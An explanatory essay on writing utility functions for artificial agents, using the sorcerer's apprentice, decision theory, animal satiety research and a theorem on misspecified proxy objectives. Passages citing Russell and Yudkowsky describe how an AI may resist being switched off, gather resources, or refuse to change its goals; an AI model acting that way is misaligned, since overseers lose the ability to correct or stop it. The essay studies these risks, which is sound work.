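# Specifying the utility function of an artificial agent: why goals and stopping conditions have to be written down

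## What a utility function is and why a machine needs one written

An artificial agent is a machine or program that chooses its actions based on the results it expects from them. To choose, it needs a way to rank those results. The standard way is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that count as better. Economists use utility functions to describe the choices of people and firms who already have preferences. A new machine has no preferences, so the engineer who builds it has to supply a utility function, or an equivalent, before it can choose at all.

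People rarely notice how much they leave out when they give someone a task. A kitchen assistant filling a pot already wants a dry floor, gets tired, and knows to stop when the pot is full. A machine has none of these traits unless someone builds them in.

### The broom and the cauldron

The standard example is the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water for him and then cannot make it stop. Most people know it from Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse plays the apprentice. *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) treats the enchantment as a computer program. Nate Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the long-term safety of AI.

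His program has three parts. One is a scoring function. Another takes any action open to the broom and predicts how high the score will be, on average, if the broom takes it. The last is a search, which goes through the actions for as long as time allows and puts out one with a high predicted score. Nearly all the difficulty of artificial intelligence lies in the prediction and the search. The scoring function can be a single line, and suppose the apprentice writes this one:

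Utility = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm, otherwise 0.

An action's outcome is uncertain, so the program scores each action by its expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where a is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given action a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome.

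Suppose the broom can reach the well through the courtyard or the library. The courtyard route is slower and gives a 0.90 chance that the cauldron is full enough by 1 pm. The library route gives a 0.96 chance, but also an even chance that water spills on the sorcerer's open books. The courtyard has an expected utility of 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90, and the library has 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0 = 0.96, so the program sends the broom through the library. Now suppose the apprentice had also written a deduction of 10 points for soaked books into the utility function.

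| Route | Chance of success | Chance of soaked books | Expected utility as written | Expected utility with the deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Library | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.96 − 5 = −4.04 |

With the extra term, the broom goes through the courtyard, but the term does not forbid the library route. If the chance of soaking the books fell below 0.6%, the library route would score higher again, because the expected deduction would be smaller than the 0.06 gained from the short cut. Anyone who writes a utility function sets trade-offs like this, even unintentionally.

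Several related terms are easy to confuse with a utility function. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation ("before noon, take the courtyard"). A reward function scores an agent's steps during training or operation, such as one point for each bucket that reaches the cauldron, and engineers train or build the agent to raise the total. The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not it is written down. The apprentice wants water for the day's chores and a workshop that looks the same when the sorcerer comes home. The apprentice's line about 90% and 1 pm is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for the intended one.

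### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows

It is not obvious that a goal should take the form of one number per outcome, averaged over chances. The usual argument for that form is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent with preferences over gambles, and it has four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two gambles.
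- Its preferences do not run in a circle.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it could never be outweighed.
- If the agent prefers one gamble to another, it still does after each has been mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

If an agent meets all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. The agent's preferences determine the utilities except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which are also the only differences between the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

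MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a Stanford talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives examples of what goes wrong when an agent breaks the conditions. Somebody who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will spend a lot of money on taxis and end up where they began. In a less obvious case, most people choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million.

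No utility function fits both answers. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first answer requires U($1m) to be greater than 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.45 × U($5m) to be greater than 0.5 × U($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5m) greater than U($1m), which contradicts the first. Yudkowsky showed how someone who gives both answers can lose money. The second pair of gambles is equivalent to a coin flip in which you play the first pair on heads and get nothing on tails. Before the flip, this person will pay a penny to switch to the $5 million gamble, and after heads will pay another penny to switch back.

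Losing two pennies is weak evidence that the common answers are wrong, and Maurice Allais, the French economist who devised choices of this type, thought those answers were reasonable. The condition about mixing is therefore debatable as an account of how people ought to choose. Yudkowsky used it for a narrower purpose. He argued that an agent advanced enough to avoid all such losses will behave as if it had a utility function, and that this makes utility functions a fair way to talk about advanced agents that nobody has built yet.

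The words "as if" matter because the theorem does not establish that a given machine contains a utility function. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Yvain, 2011) describes a robot that rolls forward, sweeps a camera round, and fires a laser at any patch where the blue value passes a threshold. An onlooker would think its goal was to rid the world of blue. But if a projector in the room casts a blue hologram, the robot will shoot at the hologram forever and leave the projector alone. If its camera is fitted with a lens that inverts colours, it will shoot at yellow things. One could invent an elaborate function that all this behaviour maximises, but only by fitting the function to the behaviour after the fact. The robot follows a rule about what its camera registers. Its builders may have had a goal, but the robot does not contain it. By the definition at the head of this section, the robot is not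 an agent, because it makes no predictions about the future to act on.

The theorem also does not determine which utility function a machine should have, since a broom that consistently ranks soaked books above dry ones meets all four conditions.

The theorem does rule out some popular alternatives. In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, the First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. MIRI's transcript repeats the computer scientist Peter Norvig's observation that if this law always takes priority, the other laws never matter, because there is always some tiny chance of harm. A law with absolute priority breaks the theorem's condition about small chances. It lets no benefit outweigh even a tiny risk of harm, so a robot that obeyed it strictly could not let anyone cross the street.

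### No weight for what is missing, and no second thoughts

In the calculation above, the books made no difference to the first result. The program might correctly predict that they would get wet, but the prediction doesn't affect the score because the scoring line has no term for books. Two actions that differ only in what happens to the library therefore score the same. Yudkowsky sketched what a person's scoring of the cauldron job would have to include: a point for a full cauldron, ten points off for a flooded workshop, a fifth of a point added if the result is funny, a thousand or more off if somebody dies, and so on with no clear end.

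A short function can be harmless in a machine with few options. If the broom could only leave the cauldron full or leave it empty, the apprentice's one-line function would rank the outcome he wants highest, and the missing terms would make no difference. They begin to matter as the machine becomes more capable and can take more actions, so a designer who tests the short function on a simple broom will not find the problem.

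Boredom is missing for the same reason as the books. A person who had to keep looking for slightly better ways to fill a cauldron would soon give up. Soares pointed out that a programmer can write a search that never gets bored, and that a programmer who wants the broom to tire has to program that too. Better search does not help either: it finds higher-scoring actions under the scoring rule and leaves the rule as it was. (Why the broom goes on pouring into a full cauldron is a further matter, to do with probabilities that never quite reach 1.)

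Soares said that an engineer could build a clever machine that judges cauldron-filling unworthy and drops it, or one that does not. Some people expect any clever enough machine to be the first kind, but Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect the second by default. Suppose that Gandhi, who does not want murders to happen, is offered a pill that would make him want to commit them. He refuses because he judges the pill by his current values. Similarly, the broom's program uses its current scoring line to score the action "Rewrite the scoring line so that it values dry books". A rewritten broom would take the slower route more often, making the cauldron a little less likely to be full by 1 pm, so the rewrite gets a low score. Whether anyone can prove this sort of stability for a realistic program that edits its own code is a harder question, and Yudkowsky claimed only some progress on it.

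### Wiener, Samuel and Russell

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), used the example of the broom long before MIRI, in a December 1959 lecture that *Science* printed the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, and that its owners can therefore step in whenever they like. Machines that learned to play checkers were already beating the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play.

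Wiener's main concern was that a machine can act much faster than its owners can understand what it is doing, so their criticism may come too late to be of use. The sorcerer's apprentice might have drowned if he had had to search his master's library for the charm that stops the broom. In Wiener's industrial example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

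Arthur Samuel replied in *Science* that September. He worked at IBM and had written the best-known of the checkers programs, so he was one of the programmers who had lost to their own machine. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, on Today in Science History, gives the core of his answer, which is that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of new technology, prints the quoted sentence with the words "Wiener to the contrary" included.

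Samuel's argument does little to resolve the problem of the broom. He was right that the broom adds nothing of its own, and the trouble in the workshop is exactly what he called a subsidiary intention, something that follows by rule from what the apprentice wrote. Soares, who agrees with Wiener about the danger, starts from Samuel's premise that the system is its source code and only ever executes what people initiated. If that is true, the system's behavior depends a good deal on what people write into it.

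Wiener and Samuel's main disagreement was over whether people would understand their machines in time. Samuel thought that understanding had to come first. Burck (1964) reported Samuel's view in a *Fortune* feature, *Will the computer outwit man?*, that a machine will do nothing until someone has shown it how to proceed, so man "will necessarily be on top". Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, but put the odds of building a reasonable copy at about those of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Nobody has built such a copy. But the most capable systems now are neural networks, distantly related to the "self-learning" circuits Burck described, and their makers set up the training without knowing step by step how the finished network works, so Wiener seems to have been nearer the truth on this point.

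Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still disagreed with Wiener, describing his later worries as an almost paranoid obsession that events had largely failed to justify. The record up to 1981 is weak evidence either way, because Wiener's warning was about machines that act on the world too fast for anyone to intervene, and there had been few of those. Samuel himself noted in 1981 that computers were mostly used to store and process information, and that the automatic factory was still not fully a reality.

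Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, later restated the problem in a passage that Soares quotes. He argued that people should be concerned about a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, rather than about machine consciousness. Quality here means the expected utility of the results, under a utility function that a human designer has presumably specified. That function may not match human values, which are very hard to define. A capable enough system will also act to keep itself running and to gain resources, because both help with almost any task. In Russell's example, a robot on its way to buy milk takes the safer of two roads because it can't bring the milk home if it is wrecked, not because it fears death. He also warned that optimisation tends to push whatever the objective omits to extreme values.

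Wiener thought machines were hard to interrupt because they act quickly, a problem that slower machines or better instruments might fix. Russell adds that the written goal can itself make a machine hard to interrupt, because a machine that is switched off does not finish its task.

### Where a designer can write the goal

The broom's goal is a line of code. Goals were normally written this way in Wiener's day. The simplest game-playing machines he described gave numerical weights to pieces won, mobility and command of the board, and played the move with the highest total. An engineer who doubts such a goal can read it in the program.

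A designer can also write the goal as a reward function and use it to train the machine. This function is just as explicit, but it acts from outside the system, strengthening some behaviour and weakening other behaviour, and the finished system need not contain a copy of it. Soares compared this with natural selection, which favoured only genetic fitness but produced people who care about love, justice and good food and who use birth control. The comparison is loose, because evolution had no engineer to inspect the results, but it shows that training can produce a goal that differs from the reward.

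Another option is to give the machine written instructions, such as "Fill the cauldron by 1 pm and keep the library dry." This sentence doesn't assign a number to any outcome. Its effect depends on how the machine interprets it and on whether anything in the machine makes it act on that interpretation. Soares stressed the second point. A system can learn a great deal about human language as part of its knowledge of the world, and its objective may not change as a result.

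Today's language-model agents, which write software or do other computer tasks on request, get their goals mainly from rewards and instructions. Developers first train a neural network to predict text, then adjust it with rewards, which may come from human ratings or from automatic checks such as whether code passes its tests. The company and the user then add instructions in ordinary language. The surrounding program may limit the network's running time or tools, but it usually doesn't score every outcome or search for the action with the highest expected score. The term "utility function" therefore describes these agents only loosely. At best, it summarises their choices to the extent that those choices are consistent, and rewording a request can change them. A user who types "fill the cauldron by 1 pm" has not told the agent to keep the sorcerer's books dry. The agent may well do so anyway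 because of its training, but the user cannot read what it learned there.

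## How animals get their goals and know when to stop

Many of a person's goals, and many of their reasons to stop, come from having a body. Animals keep conditions such as body temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. When one of these drifts, the animal feels cold, hungry or thirsty and acts, and the urge fades once the level returns to normal. The same process provides both the goal and the stopping condition, whereas a machine's designer has to supply each of them.

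### Set points and stop signals

A quantity's set point is the value at which the body holds it, and departures from that value change the activity of particular brain cells. Neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure without the usual barrier between blood and brain, become more active when the blood is too concentrated or its volume or pressure is too low, and this activity makes the animal thirsty. Hormones play a similar role for food. Ghrelin rises with hunger, insulin reflects the body's supply of carbohydrate, and leptin, which fat cells release, reflects the size of the fat stores.

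Animals stop drinking before their blood is back to normal. Water takes tens of minutes to get from the mouth into the circulation, and a simple controller that waited for the blood to recover would keep the animal drinking all that time. *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* (Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues, 2016) describes recordings from the thirst neurons of five mice that had gone without water overnight. The neurons' activity began to fall at the first lick and was well down within a minute, and the mice drank until it reached its normal level. Five minutes after they started drinking, their blood was still as concentrated as before. When the researchers silenced the same neurons with a laser, dehydrated mice did not drink until about two minutes after the researchers turned the laser off.

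The quick signal depends on liquid in the mouth. Neither the sight of water nor several hundred licks at an empty bottle affected the neurons. Strong salt water quieted them at first, like plain water, but their activity climbed again after about a minute, probably because a sensor further down the throat or in the stomach had detected the salt. The mouth provides a fast estimate of what the drink will do, and the gut corrects it. The estimate can be briefly wrong. A piece of cold, dry metal in the mouth also quieted the neurons, which may be why sucking ice is a relief.

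Animals can prepare for a disturbance in the same way. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an experiment in which animals received a distinctive cue before each daily injection of alcohol. Alcohol injections lower body temperature, but over eight days the drop gradually disappeared because the animals had learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

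Meals also end in a recognisable way. Within ten minutes of starting to eat, a rat stops, grooms itself for a while and usually goes to sleep. *Cholecystokinin elicits satiety in rats with open gastric fistulas* (Gibbs, Young and Smith, 1973) defines satiety as this sequence. Part of the signal to stop eating is a gut hormone, cholecystokinin. *Cholecystokinin decreases food intake in rats* (Gibbs, Young and Smith, 1973) reports tests on 120 rats in which injections of the hormone before a meal made hungry rats eat less, and bigger doses had a bigger effect. An effective dose did not make thirsty rats drink less, and the animals did not appear ill, so the hormone seems to curb eating in particular.

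Some reasons for quitting have nothing to do with the task. Fatigue makes any activity harder to continue, and boredom makes it less attractive the longer it goes on, so people eventually drop even a job that has no natural end. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (not) to model autonomous behaviour*, argue that goal-directed activity normally brings itself to an end, through success, abandonment or frustration. When it does not, as with a moth at a candle flame, they call it compulsive and possibly pathological. After a goal has lapsed, the animal is open to distraction for a while, which the broom never is. For example, a man looks up from his reading, hears a car horn, goes to the window and notices that the garden needs work. This is an observation about daily life, not an experimental result.

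### Reward as a fall in drive

Physiologists had long described how the body corrects a deficit, but their accounts didn't explain how an animal plans its search for food in a changing world. Theories of reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards, explained how an animal might form such a plan but took the rewards as given. Keramati and Gutkin combined the two approaches by defining reward in terms of the body's internal state.

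They start with drive, a number for how far the regulated quantities are from their set points:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the animal's internal state, hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and n and m determine how steeply drive rises with distance. If something the animal eats or drinks changes its state by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

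For a single quantity, setting n = 4 and m = 2 makes the drive equal to the squared distance from the set point. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, also used squared distance, for simulated four-legged animals that forage for two nutrients. Suppose the set point is 10, an animal is at 4, and each unit of food raises its state by 2.

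| Unit of food | State before | State after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Second | 6 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| Third | 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fourth | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The food is the same each time, but its value shrinks and then becomes negative. At the set point, eating scores −4 and doing nothing scores 0, so the animal stops without a separate rule for stopping. Food becomes rewarding again once the animal has used some energy. By contrast, the apprentice's scoring line gives the broom 1 point for any level above 90%, so extra water never lowers its score.

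The formula also accounts for some familiar behaviour. Suppose the animal at 4 can choose between one unit of food for certain and an even chance of two units or nothing. The certain unit brings a reward of 20, while the gamble brings 32 or 0, an average of 16, so the animal will avoid the risk. If water is also 6 below its set point, the reward for the first unit of food falls from 20 to about 11.5, because the thirst remains whatever the animal eats. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with evidence that one need suppresses interest in another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The effect depends on the root in the formula. With a plain sum of squared distances, which Yoshida and colleagues used, thirst would not change the value of food.

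When rewards are differences in drive, the intermediate levels of drive cancel out, so the total reward depends only on where the animal starts and finishes. An animal that goes straight from 4 to 10 collects 20 + 12 + 4 = 36. One that first lets itself drop to 2 takes a punishment of 28 and then collects 28 + 20 + 12 + 4, for the same total of 36. A learner that added up rewards in this way would have no reason to avoid nearly starving, as long as it ate eventually.

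Giving later rewards less weight solves this problem. If a reward counts for 0.9 as much with each step of delay, the direct route is worth 34.0 and the detour 24.8. Keramati and Gutkin proved that with any such discounting, the policy that earns the most discounted reward also keeps the discounted total of drive lowest. They suggest that this is why animals discount the future, but the proof shows only that discounting would be useful to a creature that learned from rewards of this kind.

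Some physiologists doubt that the body stores set points. They think a stable weight is just the level at which opposing processes happen to balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can describe such a balance with a drive function whose lowest point is the balancing level. The mathematics then still applies, but a good fit between the model and an animal does not show that the animal's brain contains a target value. The model does make some risky predictions. For example, it predicts that a very large portion should be punishing when it carries a slightly hungry animal far past its set point, whereas in older models a portion's value rises steadily with its size.

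Animals also learn from food long before they have digested it, so in the model they use taste to estimate what the food will do, and that estimate is the reward. An experiment with thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water supports this. The experimenters disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and straight into the stomach in the other. The first group learned to peck the yellow key and continued until they had had enough. The second group showed no interest in it, although the water would have relieved their thirst equally well. When the experimenters delivered water by both routes, animals stopped at the same total regardless of how it was divided. Animals seem to learn what to do from water in the mouth, but to stop based on the total swallowed or infused.

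### Experiments that remove the stop signal

If satiety signals end a meal, an animal that doesn't receive them should keep eating. *Satiety Role of the Small Intestine Examined in Sham-Feeding Rhesus Monkeys* (Gibbs, Maddison and Rolls, 1981) tested this in four monkeys. Each had a steel tube in its stomach and another in the first part of its small intestine, and the researchers could open either one to let food drain out. After a night without food, a monkey could drink chocolate-flavoured liquid from a spout for 40 minutes.

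With both tubes closed, the monkeys drank 85% of their meal in the first ten minutes, then groomed, looked around and appeared to fall asleep. When the stomach tube was open, they started at the same speed but kept drinking for almost the whole test and looked "locked" to the spout. They drank about 890 ml, 2.9 times as much as normal. Draining the food from the intestine instead doubled their intake, even though about a third of what they swallowed stayed in the stomach.

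The researchers then restored the signal by running food directly into a monkey's intestine while it was sham feeding with its stomach tube open. Forty millilitres, about 15% of a normal meal, made every monkey stop eating. Each then groomed and apparently slept as usual before it woke and started eating again. The same volume of salt water had little or no effect. Twenty millilitres of food had no clear effect, and 60 ml suppressed feeding for the rest of the test. The monkeys kept eating for 4 to 8 minutes after an infusion ended, which suggested to the researchers that a hormone carries the signal through the blood.

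Signals from outside the intestine can also end a meal. If the outlet of a rat's stomach is closed, so that no food can reach the intestine, the rat still eats a meal of ordinary size. *Meal Patterns and Food Choices of Female Rats Fed a Cafeteria-Style Diet* notes that rats drink roughly their usual amount the first time food drains from their stomachs, and drink more only in later tests, so habit can end a meal for a while without signals from the gut. A blowfly has fewer other ways to stop, and may eat until it bursts when experimenters cut the nerves to its abdomen.

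Sham drinking, in which swallowed water drains out of the body, gives similar results. According to *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*, sham-drinking animals drink far more than they need, and many continue until they appear fatigued. Running water into the intestine reduces their drinking but doesn't stop it. Presumably, the fast signal from the mouth keeps an animal from drinking more only if a signal from the gut soon follows.

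Experimenters can also make an animal thirsty when it does not need water. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, mice licked a water spout 508 times on average when experimenters switched on their thirst neurons with light, compared with 3 times for control mice. Other work, reviewed in *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, suggests that this stimulation is unpleasant, so the mice may have been drinking to get rid of a feeling that water could not relieve.

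Leptin acts over weeks and months. A few children are born unable to make it because of a fault in a single gene. They are hungry almost all the time and become severely obese when very young. Regular leptin injections sharply reduce their appetite, and they lose a great deal of weight. This is strong evidence that ordinary eating depends on a signal from fat, but a lack of leptin does not explain most obesity. Most obese people have plenty of leptin, because they have plenty of fat, and extra leptin does little for them.

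Electrical stimulation of the brain goes further, since it can reward an animal without meeting any need. In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever for a brief current through an electrode in their brains, particularly in the septal area, deep in the forebrain. When the current was off, they soon stopped pressing. In later experiments rats pressed for hours, to the point of exhaustion, and some that had only a short time each day to choose between food and the current chose the current and starved. In Keramati and Gutkin's terms, the rats were getting reward with no change in their internal state, so they never approached a set point. Bodily state still has some influence on how hard a rat will work for the current, however, because hunger makes the current more effective at some electrode sites.

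### Drives and reproductive fitness

Animals regulate their needs indirectly, through signals that usually, but not always, match those needs. Koopmans (1978), in *Regulation of Food Intake During Long-Term Loss of Food from the Intestines*, studied rats that were losing much of what they ate from their intestines. Rats eat more when an experimenter waters down their food, but these rats did not eat more for five days.

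Rats that are short of sodium will drink strong salt solutions that they would otherwise avoid. They accept lithium chloride as readily as sodium chloride, even though lithium does nothing for the deficit, because the nerve fibres on the tongue that respond to sodium also respond to lithium. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, fitted the drive-reduction model to this appetite. Their simulated rats also chose the two salts about equally, but this is weak evidence for the model because the researchers had assumed that the salts taste the same to an inexperienced rat. They also report that agents tuned to the rats' behaviour reproduced the dopamine signals in real rats' brains, which is a better test of the model.

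A taste for sodium is thus a proxy for needing it, and the drives as a whole are proxies for leaving descendants. Natural selection could not produce that goal in animals directly, and most animals could not have used it. It favoured hunger, thirst, lust, fear and affection for the young because creatures with these drives tended to leave more descendants in the places where our ancestors lived.

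People now understand what selection favoured and mostly don't care. They drink diet soda for its sweetness, though it has almost none of the energy that sweetness used to indicate. Few men are eager to donate to sperm banks, though a man who wanted descendants above all would be. A similar problem in machine learning is goal misgeneralisation, where a trained agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its reward expressed. We can't estimate from the evolutionary case how often training will have this result. The drives also haven't failed completely as proxies, since they kept people surviving and reproducing through enormous changes in how they live, and there are now more than eight billion people.

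Not every human pursuit has a satiety signal. Many people with more money than they can spend keep working for more. In the drive-reduction model, money gets its value because people learn that it predicts food, warmth and safety, but this does not imply that they should ever have enough. Money can be saved for needs that have not arisen yet, so no amount of it overshoots a set point as a fourth unit of food does. Each extra pound may add less value for a rich person, but it does not reduce the total. Status is even harder to have enough of, because it depends on what other people have, and a rival can overtake someone who stops. If these pursuits end at all, it is usually because of tiredness, boredom or some other need.

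Bodily regulation can also fail for basic needs such as food. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a bonus to the reward for very sweet, fatty or salty food, which the animal receives regardless of hunger. Suppose the bonus is 6 per unit in the worked example. The fourth unit then scores −4 + 6 = 2, so the animal eats it. The fifth scores −12 + 6 = −6, so the animal stops at 12, above its set point of 10. Their simulated animals also settled above their set point. The model assumes the bonus, so it shows how a fixed pleasure could override satiety but doesn't explain where the pleasure comes from. Keramati and Gutkin point to evidence that rich foods trigger a large release of dopamine and that satiety signals may fail to block it. Addictive drugs act on the same circuits more directly. A drug can be strongly rewarding without correcting any deficit, and heavy use can create a new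 deficit, withdrawal, that only more of the drug relieves.

Animals have evolved, under long testing, many bodily mechanisms that can stop their behavior, whereas the broom has only one line of code. Even so, having a body does not guarantee that an animal wants the right things or stops in time.

### Do living things set their own goals?

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks that animals differ from machines in something more basic than having mechanisms that make them stop. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that living things set their own goals, whereas algorithms are only ever given theirs. His argument begins with self-production. A cell's metabolism makes the parts of proteins and membranes, the proteins fold properly only in the cell's regulated interior, and the membranes and their transport proteins maintain that interior. Each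 process depends on the others, and together they keep making the cell.

Jaeger says that an organism's primary goal, to go on existing, comes from this organisation without anyone supplying it. Even a bacterium swimming towards food is acting on its own behalf. An algorithm has no comparable stake in anything, because a person supplies its instructions, data and objective, even when the objective is as general as completing phrases in a human language. Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes, choose between tasks and model the world, but says they do so for somebody else. He concludes that they are not agents, and that discussion of AI should focus on the narrow tools that exist.

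Jaeger accepts that programmers can simulate self-production, and have done so in simple form for decades, but he denies that a simulation would be real self-production. He argues mathematically that any algorithmic model of an organism must be incomplete. He also argues that software is separate from the hardware it runs on, while a cell's "code" builds the machinery that reads it. Both arguments concern algorithms on digital computers, and he expects that if anyone ever creates general intelligence, they will do it in a biological laboratory.

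Di Paolo and Iizuka had already taken a different view of what self-production requires. Like Jaeger, they think a system whose design is fixed entirely from outside has its designer's goals. But they define autonomy as a network of processes that sustain one another and would each run down alone, and they think patterns of behaviour, or even social interactions, might meet this definition as well as metabolism does. If so, a designer could set up the conditions for such a network to form and let it develop its own goals, without building an artificial cell. Nobody had done this when they wrote, and they said their own robot models were far from achieving it.

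A simpler objection is that animals did not choose their drives either. A mouse gets thirsty because its ancestors' genes built thirst neurons, and it no more chose the set point of its blood than the broom chose the 90% mark. Jaeger could answer that selection is not a person with a purpose, and that the mouse's thirst, unlike the broom's target, helps keep the mouse alive. These differences are real, but they concern where a goal comes from and whom it serves. Neither affects how effectively a machine pursues its goal, so the apprentice's broom would still flood the workshop despite failing Jaeger's test for agency.

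## Choosing what the function must measure

To turn an intention into a utility function, a designer chooses terms, which are the quantities the function counts, and weights, which determine how much of one quantity makes up for a loss of another. With the apprentice's deduction for soaked books, for example, the broom would accept up to a 10% chance of soaking them to fill a cauldron that would otherwise stay empty. If the apprentice would refuse that trade, his weights are wrong, even if his list of terms is complete.

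### Why the list is hard to finish

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in two essays that the list will not be complete. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a machine that repeatedly resets time until a chosen outcome happens. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. Adding the word "alive" would rule out that outcome, but would still allow one in which she survives with terrible injuries or somebody else dies in her place. A firefighter, like the kitchen assistant with the pot, would not need to be told any of this.

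Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* argues that omitting a single value can ruin the result even when all the others are right. His example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the wish for variety might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. He claimed that more than one value would be fatal to omit, but not that every omission would be fatal. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) traces this use of the word "fragile" to that essay.

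Both essays are thought experiments about machines that can bring about almost anything. They show how an omission could be disastrous, but not how often it would be. Soares used a similar thought experiment about a box that takes any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the function's value extremely large. He said he would know how to use the box to cause a random catastrophe, but not how to do any good with it.

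Russell warned that optimisation tends to push omitted variables to extreme values. Suppose the apprentice scores the broom on buckets per hour, and the broom can carry water slightly faster by spilling more of it. The score includes no penalty for spilling, so the broom will spill as much as it takes to maximise the number of buckets. A variable that doesn't affect the score, such as the colour of the curtains, will probably stay the same.

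### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which Russell's warning always comes true. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that counts only some of them. The main assumptions are:

- The person is better off with more of any attribute, and the robot's score rises with each attribute it counts.
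- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- The objective never changes, and the robot keeps improving its score towards the highest value possible.
- A big enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad for the person.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

Under these conditions, the robot eventually reduces the person's well-being below any given level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true regardless of which attributes the designer counted or how the robot searches.

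The proof starts with the state of the world that gives the robot its highest score among those the person would find tolerable. In that state, the robot can still raise its score by slightly reducing an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on one that the score includes. The highest scores must therefore lie outside the tolerable states.

For example, suppose a household divides a budget of 12 among food, heating and medicine, which each cost 1 per unit. Its true utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, but the proxy counts only food. Under the true utility, going from 1 unit of a good to 2 adds as much utility as going from 5 to 10.

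| Food | Heating | Medicine | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 3.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 11.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.47 | −2.14 |

The proxy rises at every step. True utility rises with it at first, because the household is short of food, and peaks when the three amounts are equal. The household remains better off than at the start until food reaches about 8.1 units. After that it is worse off, and its utility falls without limit as heating and medicine approach zero. Someone who watched only the first part of this process would conclude that the proxy worked.

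Small changes to the example remove the problem. If the household's contract guaranteed at least 2 units of each good, the robot would stop at 8, 2 and 2, where utility is 3.47, slightly higher than at the start. If the three goods were perfect substitutes, only their total would matter, so every division of the budget would give the same utility and the proxy would do no harm. The theorem therefore applies where people need some of everything and nothing protects the attributes the designer left out.

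Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts to users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but includes only two of these in the objective. In their calculations, overall utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two were included.

### A complete list with the wrong weights

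Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only objectives that leave something out. Cross and colleagues report a criticism that Neth made in 2026, that a designer might instead count everything in an oversimplified way. The household example shows that this can be just as bad. Suppose the proxy counts all three goods but gives food ten times the weight of the others:

Proxy = 10 × ln(food) + ln(heating) + ln(medicine)

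The division with the highest score is now 10, 1 and 1, which lowers the household's utility from 3.41 to 2.30.

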